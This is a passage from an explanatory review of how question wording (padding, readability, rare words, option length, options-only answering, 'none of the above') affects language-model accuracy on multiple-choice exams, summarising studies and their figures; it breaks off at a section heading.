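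Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the two relevant paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less in that case. Repetition adds no new facts, reasoning steps or irrelevant text, so this is the best evidence that length alone can reduce accuracy. The losses were much larger when irrelevant text separated the relevant paragraphs. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised accuracy, but for every model except GPT-4 it helped about as much with short texts as with long ones, so their accuracy still fell as texts got longer.

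In most of the padding experiments, accuracy fell markedly beyond 500 tokens, which is long for an exam question. An average question in the larger AMBOSS study has about 330 tokens, assuming roughly four characters per token.

The short versions also provide some evidence about wordiness, which few experiments test on its own. To make the text sound natural, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information. One paragraph describes Julie's age as a truth "unchanging like the northern star". GPT-4 still answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly when the text was about 250 tokens long, so this much wordiness barely affected its accuracy on an easy task.

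### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy to irrelevant details in mathematics problems. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of Bangla school problems, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% when the researchers added two details that were related to the problem but useless for solving it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that errors increase with the number of distracting details, and increase faster in problems that need more reasoning steps. A test on easy questions may therefore underestimate how much irrelevant details reduce accuracy on hard ones.

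The closest evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before each question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added unrelated documents, unrelated chat histories, or misleading passages that a language model had written for the question. The table shows the results for the Shakespeare extracts and the unrelated documents.

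| Model | Added text | Question alone | With added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Shakespeare | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Shakespeare | 84.1% | 82.6% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Shakespeare | 85.1% | 82.1% | −3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Shakespeare | 81.6% | 78.0% | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Shakespeare | 78.3% | 57.6% | −20.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Documents | 78.2% | 75.3% | −2.9 |
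| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Documents | 81.6% | 76.5% | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Documents | 79.0% | 71.3% | −7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Documents | 84.4% | 72.0% | −12.4 |

With 198 questions, differences of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance. The losses for gpt-oss-120b with Shakespeare and for Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for that. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the set-up. Without added text, gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same in both studies, but with it the model lost 21 points in one and 3 in the other. An examiner therefore can't take a model's loss on one test and apply it to a different test.

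The most misleading text did not always lower accuracy the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8% with passages written to mislead it, only slightly below the 72.0% it scored with unrelated documents. An unrelated chat history lowered gpt-oss-120b's score the most, to 65.9%.

Rodionov and colleagues found that all five models they tested reasoned less when an extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 3,711 tokens of reasoning with the extract and 10,762 without it. When the researchers read another model's reasoning, they found no sign that the plays had disrupted it. The model dismissed the extract in a few words and started on the problem.

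The irrelevant text mostly shortened the checking that comes after a first answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer after 12% fewer tokens than usual, but the reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. The researchers then cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. It finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The 128 tokens, about a paragraph, are as much irrelevant text as an exam question might contain, and they had only a small effect on when the model stopped.

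Less checking reduces accuracy only slightly on easy questions. When Rodionov and colleagues sorted 30 olympiad problems by difficulty, most of the loss in accuracy was on the medium and hard ones. If an exam's long questions are also its hard ones, this could produce a misleading correlation between length and accuracy, because models may skip the most checks on the questions that need them.

### Length compared with competing information

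Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, kept the length of the text constant and varied the filler. Small open models had to find a secret code in the text, such as the code of "the river", and repeat it. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. When statements about other secret codes filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

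Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five models found the right code 97% to 100% of the time when the text contained no such statement, and 25% to 52% of the time when it contained at least one. Statements about the codes of other things did little harm, even though they looked just like the statement with the right code.

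This distinction may explain why the results of two earlier experiments seem to conflict. Shi and colleagues found that related sentences did more harm than unrelated ones, while Levy and colleagues found that extracts from books usually did more harm than paragraphs resembling the relevant ones. But Levy and colleagues excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the question, so their similar padding contained nothing that a model could confuse with the facts it needed. The sentences about Claire's father and the five small kiwis, however, each contain a number that a model could plausibly use.

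Liu also challenges a 2025 experiment by Du and colleagues that seemed to prove that length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues hid the padding from the model's attention but kept the position numbering as if those thousands of tokens were still visible, and accuracy still fell. When Liu repeated this on MMLU, two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. In the secret-code task, however, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. The drop there came from the gap in the numbering, which doesn't occur in training, and the same could be true of MMLU.

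Some forms of added length can lower accuracy, however. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu leaves open whether length by itself harms reasoning, and the models in these tests were far smaller than the ones people normally use.

In ordinary exam questions, the harder reasoning or distracting details that can come with extra length probably affect accuracy more than the length itself. Repeated text, blank space and long extracts from plays can all lower accuracy, but mostly in amounts that no examiner would put in a question. But a single competing detail in a problem a few sentences long lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 15 points. The negative correlations between length and accuracy on the Polish and US-style exams could therefore reflect harder reasoning, distracting details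 or both. Only the distracting details could be a wording effect, and an examiner can't separate the two causes by counting words.

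## Vocabulary, readability and sentence structure

Two questions of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. For example, one might use "cardiac insufficiency" instead of "heart failure", or one long sentence instead of three short ones. Most research on these features compares existing questions rather than rewriting them.

### Measures of vocabulary and readability

Here is a plain version of the potassium question, without the options:

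> A woman has heart failure. She takes the four drugs listed below. Which of them is most likely to raise the level of potassium in her blood?

And here is a dense one:

> Which of the four medications enumerated below, all of which are being administered to a woman with cardiac insufficiency, is most likely to precipitate hyperkalaemia?

Both ask for the same fact, provided the examinee knows the word "hyperkalaemia".

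Word rarity is how seldom a word appears in a large collection of texts, where "drugs" is common and "hyperkalaemia" is rare. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The dense version has harder words but a lower ratio (22/25 = 0.88) than the plain version (25/27 = 0.93), because the ratio only measures repetition. It tends to fall as a text gets longer because words such as "the" recur.

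Clause nesting means placing one clause inside another. In the dense version, the clause about the woman separates "which of the four medications" from its verb, "is", so the reader has to remember that phrase until the verb appears.

Flesch Reading Ease combines the length of sentences and the length of words into one score, which is higher for easier texts:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words/sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables/words)

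| | Plain version | Dense version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 27 | 25 |
| Sentences | 3 | 1 |
| Syllables | 36 | 53 |
| Words per sentence | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Syllables per word | 1.33 | 2.12 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 84.9 | 2.1 |

The dense version is two words shorter but scores 83 points lower on the readability formula. Longer words account for 67 of those points and the longer sentence for 16. The formula ignores how rare a word is, so "croup" counts the same as "cough", and it also ignores how deeply clauses are nested.

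In a text this short, changing a single word can change the score a lot. Replacing "hyperkalaemia" with "a high potassium level" raises the dense version's score from 2.1 to 12.2. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written descriptions of art, calls the score coarse for texts of two or three sentences. When the researchers recomputed 150 scores, 18 changed by up to 6.7 points because of how the software handled apostrophes.

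The score also depends on the subject. An examiner who asks about hydrochlorothiazide has to use a seven-syllable word. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, studied a related formula that turns the same two quantities into a US school grade. The words in the first half of a text, even with common ones such as "the" left out, predicted the grade of the second half with a correlation of 0.88 in 3,021 British texts and 0.78 in 500 American ones. These texts were far longer than exam questions, and Ehara doesn't separate subject from style. But if a model does worse on less readable questions, their subject could be the reason.

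### Readability and accuracy on existing exams

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three OpenAI models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) practice exams. GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, o3-mini 83% and o1 91%. For each model, the median Flesch readability score was nearly the same for questions it got right and wrong. The researchers conclude that simpler wording is unlikely to improve accuracy.

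This is evidence against a large effect, but the scores are a poor measure of how the questions are worded. The 900 questions from the first level of the exam average 146 characters, about as long as the plain version above, so a single word can change a question's score considerably. Questions from the other two levels come with case descriptions and average more than 2,000 characters, so their scores mostly reflect the wording of the case description. Both problems would make a real effect harder to see, and so would easier material in the densely worded questions.

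The errors o1 made offer some support for the researchers' view. Even when it could consult extracts from the CFA curriculum, o1 got 112 questions wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues attributed 68 of these errors to missing or wrong knowledge and 36 to faulty reasoning, which includes misreading the question. Misreading therefore probably explains less than a third of these errors.

*A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (Ram and Qian, 2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with GPT-3.5. The model correctly answered about 60% of more than 10,000 questions from medical entrance exams. Ram and Qian found no difference between the questions it got right and those it got wrong in basic text counts, such as words per question and characters per word, or in scores on readability formulas, including Flesch's.

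Ram and Qian's evidence consists of scatterplots without correlations or confidence intervals, so they could have missed a small effect. They also conclude that complicated synonyms can't lower the model's accuracy, although they didn't replace any words to test this. Accuracy clearly varied by subject, from 48% in dentistry to 72% in psychiatry, and was about 6% lower on questions containing "except".

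Ram and Qian then trained a small language model to predict from a question's text whether GPT-3.5 would answer it correctly. The predictions were right about 61% of the time, which is no better than predicting success for every question. But GPT-3.5's accuracy was 54% on the half of the questions predicted to be hardest for it, compared with 61% on all of them, so the predictions did contain some information.

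Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used 19 features of a question's text to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. The features include length, type-token ratio, Flesch-Kincaid grade and the presence of a negation. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

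| Benchmark | Model | AUC from question text |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.64 |
| MATH (mathematics) | GPT-4o | 0.63 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.56 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.54 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.54 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.50 |

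All 19 features together therefore predict little on four of the seven rows and only moderately on the rest. Moran and Whiting don't report how much each feature contributes. LegalBench also combines many kinds of legal task, so a question's length or opening word may simply indicate which task it belongs to. Their main subject is whether models can accurately assess their own abilities. They tested 20 models for this, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their predictions from question text cover only five older ones.

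### Seventeen features in 369,837 queries

A much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), looked at features separately. It collected 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, about 22% of them multiple-choice and the rest asking for a written answer. GPT-4o, the only model tested, first labelled whether each question had each of 17 features, such as negation or rare words. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, also counted the clauses.

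The researchers then had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question, to make it harder for the model to succeed by remembering the original. They called a question safe if none of the six answers was wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if at least four were. Of the questions, 31% were risky. An odds ratio above 1 in this study means that a question with the feature is more likely to fall into a worse category.

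| Feature | Share of questions | Odds ratio | Rank correlation with risk | Adjusted change in share of risky questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 17.9% | 2.38 | 0.271 | +21 points |
| Clause complexity | 16.5% | 1.76 | 0.155 | +10 points |
| Negation | 4.3% | 1.36 | 0.028 | Not reported |
| Rare words | 10.6% | 1.10 | 0.055 | +1.5 points |

The researchers calculated the last column by weighting the questions so that those with and without a feature were alike in their other features, dataset and format. They give no figure for negation because too few questions were comparable.

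Lack of specificity has the largest effect, but this is not an effect of wording alone, because when a question leaves out necessary information, the model also has to guess what the questioner means. GPT-4o's instructions give the example "Tell me about Tesla", which could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. In a multiple-choice exam, the answer options usually make the intended meaning clear.

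The small odds ratio for rare words can't show that they are harmless, because GPT-4o labelled the original questions but answered only the paraphrases, which it had to write in different words. If the original contained "hyperkalaemia" and a paraphrase said "a high potassium level", that paraphrase didn't test the model on the rare word. The result for complex clauses could have the same problem if the paraphrases simplified them.

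### Large in one column, negligible in another

Negation has the third-highest odds ratio in the table but the lowest correlation. In their introduction, Watson and colleagues list complex negation among the features with minimal association with wrong answers, but in their findings they list negation among those with strong positive associations.

The two figures are compatible because negation is uncommon. If 31% of questions are risky, an odds ratio of 1.36 raises the share to about 38%, or 7 points, for questions with a negation. For a feature that is either present or absent, the correlation is roughly

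r ≈ d × √(q(1 − q))/√(p(1 − p))

where d is the difference in the share of risky questions, q is the share of questions with the feature and p is the overall share of risky questions. With d = 0.07, q = 0.043 and p = 0.31, r is 0.03, almost exactly the published value. If half of all questions contained a negation, the same 7-point difference would give a correlation of 0.08. The odds ratio describes the added risk for a question that contains "not", while the correlation describes how much negation helps to sort the whole collection into safe and risky questions. An examiner deciding whether to use "not" in a question needs the first figure.

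For rare words, by contrast, the correlation (0.055) corresponds to a larger difference in the share of risky questions than the odds ratio (1.10) does, about 8 percentage points compared with 2. Only the odds ratio is adjusted for the other features, so most of the 8 points probably come from features that tend to accompany rare words.

Statistical significance doesn't help much in choosing between the columns, because there are so many questions that even a correlation of −0.013, for domain-specific language, has a p-value below 0.00001. The odds ratio for the same feature is 1.00.

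### Errors in labels written by a model

GPT-4o's labels and the parser's counts gave opposite results for sentence structure. Questions that GPT-4o labelled as having complex clauses were riskier (odds ratio 1.76), but questions in which the parser counted more clauses were safer (odds ratio 0.77).

The format of the questions may explain part of this. Some came with a passage that contained the answer, and only 8% of these were risky, compared with 45% of open questions without a passage. If the parser also counted the clauses in the passages, a high count would mainly indicate that the model had a text to consult. The published odds ratios don't adjust for format. The regression also includes both measures, so the figure of 1.76 compares questions that GPT-4o labels as complex with others that have the same number of clauses, rather than complex sentences with simple ones.

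Random labelling errors, like those from the word list in the Thai study, usually make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose 4% of questions contain a negation, and the labelling model finds all of them but also labels 2% of the other questions as negative. About a third of the questions labelled as negative would then contain no negation, and the measured difference in risk would shrink by about a third. The same error rate would matter much less for a feature found in half of all questions.

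Watson and colleagues expect these labelling errors to weaken their estimates but not reverse them. That holds only if the errors are unrelated to whether GPT-4o answers correctly. GPT-4o both labelled and answered the questions, so it may have tended to label questions it had trouble understanding as complex or unspecific. The label would then partly measure the model's difficulty with the question, and the odds ratio would be too high.

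The labels can also mix difficult wording with difficult subject matter. The instructions for labelling rare words count technical terms as rare, and give as an example a question about the pathophysiology of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. A model that gets this question wrong may not know the word, or may know it but lack the medical knowledge to answer.

A language model's yes-or-no verdict also determines which answers count as wrong. The researchers' formula gives this verdict a weight of 0.6 and two measures of text similarity a combined weight of 0.4. Because the threshold is 0.5, the similarity measures can never overturn the verdict.

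### Experiments with rare words and complex sentences

In a test of grammar, *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced common words in sentences with rarer ones while keeping the grammatical rule the same. When six models answered yes-or-no questions about one type of passive sentence, their average accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. For agreement between a noun and a pronoun such as "herself", it fell from 98% to 89%.

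These constructions had some of the larger losses, but the result depends on how the researchers obtain the answer. For one construction with "there", accuracy fell by 12 points on the yes-or-no questions but rose by 3 when the researchers used the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. The researchers also caution that rare words don't always fit a construction equally well, so failure to apply the grammatical rule doesn't fully explain the losses. The experiment shows that vocabulary can affect a model's answers, but judging grammar is a different task from answering an exam question, where the rare word is often part of the subject being tested.

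*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) measured the syntactic complexity of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. For every model tested, the problems it got wrong had a higher average complexity score than the ones it got right. As with question length, this could be because the more complex problems require more reasoning steps.

The researchers then rephrased the problems that the models had got wrong, and the models solved some of them. This is better evidence, but it probably overstates the benefit. A model that answers inconsistently will solve some failed problems on a second attempt even if the wording stays the same. Because the researchers rephrased only the failures, they also couldn't measure how many correct answers the new wording would have made wrong.

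### Words that stand in for topics

Some studies look for individual words that predict success. Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT’s performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, gave GPT-3.5 2,377 practice questions for the first part of the US medical licensing exam in June 2023. It answered 2,351 of them and got 55.8% of those right. The researchers then compared questions with and without each of 17 words and phrases. Three differences had a p-value below 0.05:

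| Word or phrase | Accuracy when present | Accuracy when absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most likely/probable cause" | 44.1% | 51.2% | 0.032 |
| "ECG" | 42.9% | 55.6% | 0.021 |
| "Serology" | 61.1% | 53.8% | 0.005 |

The figures in the first row can't both be right if every question belongs to one of the two groups, because the overall accuracy of 55.8% would have to lie between them.

The word "ECG", the abbreviation for a recording of the heart's electrical activity, suggests that a question is about the heart. GPT-3.5 answered 42.9% of questions with "ECG" correctly, close to its 44.7% on all cardiovascular questions, so a weakness in cardiology would explain the result without any effect of the word. A similar explanation fits "serology", which refers to blood tests for antibodies, less well. Accuracy on immune system questions was 60.9%, almost the same as on questions with "serology",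 but there were only 110 immune system questions. The published percentages imply that several hundred questions contained "serology", so many must have come from other topics.

Knoedler and colleagues also attribute these two results to content, suggesting that serology questions contain numbers the model can compare, while ECG questions describe patterns it has to interpret. The phrase "most likely cause" affects the task as well as the wording, because it requires the examinee to work backwards from symptoms to a cause. Replacing "cause" with "treatment" would produce a different question. To test the phrasing alone, a researcher would have to keep the task the same, for example by changing "What is the most likely cause of her symptoms?" to "What most likely explains her symptoms?"

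Testing 17 words and phrases also makes chance findings more likely. If none of them made any difference and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58

Three or more significant results would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so chance could explain all three, but that is not very likely. It is harder to tell which of them are real. The Bonferroni correction, a strict method for multiple tests, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/17 = 0.003. None of the three p-values is that low. The researchers also compared 11 age groups and 18 medical topics, so a threshold covering all their comparisons would be even stricter.

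## Wording of the answer options

The wording of the options can raise a score as well as lower it, because an examiner may give away the correct answer without meaning to. Here is the potassium question with a more cautious key:

> Which of these drugs is most likely to raise the potassium level in her blood?
>
> A. Furosemide
> B. Hydrochlorothiazide
> C. Insulin
> D. Spironolactone, especially at higher doses or if her kidneys already work poorly

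Someone who doesn't know the subject may still be able to pick the correct answer from its wording. Examiners may have to defend the correct answer against complaints, so they add conditions that make it strictly true, and they have no reason to do the same for the wrong options. Experienced examinees know this and choose the longest, most qualified option when they have to guess.

### Longer and shorter options

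Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, tested whether the length of an option affects which answer models choose. They had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options in MMLU questions without adding hints, so that "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then replaced either the correct option or one wrong option with its longer version and left the other three unchanged.

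| Model | One wrong option longer | Original options | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 76.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 65.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6% | 85.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6% | 73.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3% | 60.3% | 89.0% |

Lengthening the correct option raised every model's accuracy, and lengthening a wrong option lowered it. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but Qwen's accuracy was 18.5 points higher when the correct option was lengthened than when a wrong one was, while the difference for GPT-4o was 6.4 points. A model's accuracy on the original questions therefore doesn't determine how much option length affects its answers.

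The effect was smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions which most of the models answered more accurately. GPT-4o's accuracy on it stayed between 95.5% and 97.1%. The smaller effect would make sense if models rely on length mainly when they are unsure of the answer.

GPT-4o had the correct answers when it rewrote the options, so it could have unintentionally added hints. The researchers checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in one, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Hints at that rate can't explain the smallest model's gain of 29 points, but they could account for some of GPT-4o's gain of 4.5 points.

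Models' answers may depend on whether an option stands out as well as on how long it is. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, so that the correct one stood out as the only short option, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same as on the original questions, and Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 78.8% to 82.4%.

In questions about pictures, by contrast, a short correct option among long wrong ones lowered accuracy. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) gave models photographs of birds, each with four descriptions to choose from. The table gives the results for descriptions that didn't name the species.

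| Model | All options short | All options long | Only the correct option short | Only the correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 71.2% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 66.0% | 71.7% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 65.3% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, so reasoning doesn't remove the preference for long options. A longer description also gives the model more details to compare with the picture, so the loss from a short correct option is best measured against the questions whose options were all short. By that measure, GPT-4o lost 18 points and o4-mini lost 22, while Claude lost nothing. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less with length when the options named the species, from 80.3% to 95.8%. The researchers also found that blurring the pictures made models favour long options more, which again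 suggests that length matters most when a model is unsure.

### True-or-false versions and replaced nouns

Zhao and colleagues also turned each multiple-choice question into two true-or-false judgements, one about the correct option and one about a randomly chosen wrong option, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. In the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which have no options, they replaced nouns that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the names of people and animals.

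| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU, true or false | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, nouns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 30.3% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 54.7% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.0% | 69.1% | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 63.5% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | 54.5% | 71.3% | 64.1% |
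| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 59.5% | 86.7% | 79.5% |

A blind guesser would score 25% on both MMLU versions, but the two versions require different knowledge. Suppose a student thinks spironolactone is 70% likely to raise potassium and insulin 55% likely. The student correctly chooses spironolactone in the multiple-choice question, but marks both statements as true in the other version and gets no credit. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models often choose the best option without having ruled out the rest. GPT-4o's 25-point drop is therefore poor evidence of a wording effect.

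Every model lost between 3 and 10 points when nouns were replaced, even though the arithmetic should have stayed the same. Some of this loss may come from faulty replacements. If a problem relies on the reader knowing that a spider has eight legs, replacing "spider" with "beetle" changes the answer. The researchers report a manual check of the lengthened options but not of the replaced nouns. More fanciful replacements lowered scores further. Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.0% when the new words were similar to the old ones and 70.7% when they were fanciful, such as "alien gemstone" for "apple". These versions also changed verbs, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing nouns. None of the models in this study was a reasoning model.

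### Answering without the question

Researchers can check the answer options for clues to the correct answer by giving a model the options without the question. With four options, the model should do no better than chance unless the options contain such clues.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks, showing them the answer options without the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin was 33 points, when Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

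The researchers then looked for explanations. To test whether the models had memorised the answer letters, they showed the question with four blank or identical options, and the models did hardly better than the baseline. They also had models judge each option separately, without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. Finally, the researchers had the models guess the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases from ARC, Llama 2 chose the correct answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

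Guessing a question from its answer options can take knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist who sees only the options furosemide, hydrochlorothiazide, insulin and spironolactone might notice that the first three lower potassium and the last raises it. The pharmacist could then work out what the examiner probably asked and choose spironolactone, using the same knowledge that the question tests.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model's success without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. They tested 12 newer models, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. If reasoning mainly helped models find clues in the options, it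 would probably help more when they see only the options.

Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' reasoning texts. In some, the model relied on a shallow clue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the missing question. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as "soft evidence". A model might also reconstruct a question it saw in training, though none of the guesses matched an original word for word.

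In one of their examples, the model clearly used a shortcut. The question was which option could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. The engine was the odd one out for a reason unrelated to exothermic reactions, whereas spironolactone differs from the other drugs in the property being tested.

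Very simple programs can use such shortcuts too. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite a result by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on the benchmark TruthfulQA without being given the question. Unlike a language model, a decision tree can't work out the question from the answer options, so the options in this benchmark must contain strong surface clues.

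A model that scores well when shown only the answer options may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compared how models ranked on ordinary questions with how they ranked on a set designed to penalise any model that ignored the question. It concludes that differences in how well models can answer from the options alone don't mainly determine the ordinary ranking. Clues in the options could therefore inflate every model's score without changing the ranking much.

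Raman and colleagues measured how much the options add when the question is visible. They compared multiple-choice accuracy with accuracy on the same questions without options, and corrected for guessing:

gain from the options = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly without options should score 85% with four options if it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, because it will guess a quarter of the remaining 20% correctly. If it scores 90%, the options have raised its accuracy by 5 points more than guessing would.

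Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, large models that could see the options while reasoning tended to do significantly better than they did without options. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to accuracy without options. Clues in the options may not explain all of the gain, because options also show what form the answer should take and let a model catch calculation errors.

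Recent strong models seem to gain less from ruling out weak distractors. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combined the options of several questions into one list and had models match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should lose nothing, but one that finds it by ruling out the other three options now faces more plausible wrong options. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The length of the list doesn't explain the losses, because when the extra options were unrelated, all the text models did at least as well as on the ordinary questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash still lost 7.5 points on the science questions of GPQA. The models answered with little or no reasoning.

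### "None of the above" as the correct answer

A common way to remove clues from the correct option is to replace it. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct answer. They used MMLU and a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. They report relative drops in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as a drop of 10%. The table shows some of the English results.

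| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Relative drop | Private exam, original | Private exam, altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 16.7% | 60% | 54% | 10.0% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27.0% | 92% | 77% | 16.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 27.5% | 52% | 26% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31.0% | 85% | 69% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53.5% | 87% | 53% | 39.1% |
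| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 9% | 86.4% | 72% | 14% | 80.6% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32% | 3% | 90.6% | 40% | 3% | 92.5% |

Across all models and both exams, the drops ranged from 10% to 92.5%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, held up best. DeepSeek had the smaller drops, but o3-mini scored higher on both altered exams. Llama 2's relative drop on MMLU was about as small as o3-mini's only because Llama 2 started at 40% accuracy, not far above guessing.

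Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the drops to memorisation, since a model can no longer succeed by recalling which answer goes with a question. Their evidence is that the average drop was 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on the private exam. This difference is small, and the exams also differ in subjects and difficulty.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 28 models, which could write out their reasoning. Average accuracy on the MMLU questions they selected was 73.8%. It fell to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct option, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest accuracy when "None of the above" was the correct answer, at 65.7%, down from 90.8% on the original questions. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%.

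People also find questions harder when "None of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on these questions. This relative drop of 32% is smaller than the models' 53%, but the students and the models answered different questions.

### A clue removed or a harder task

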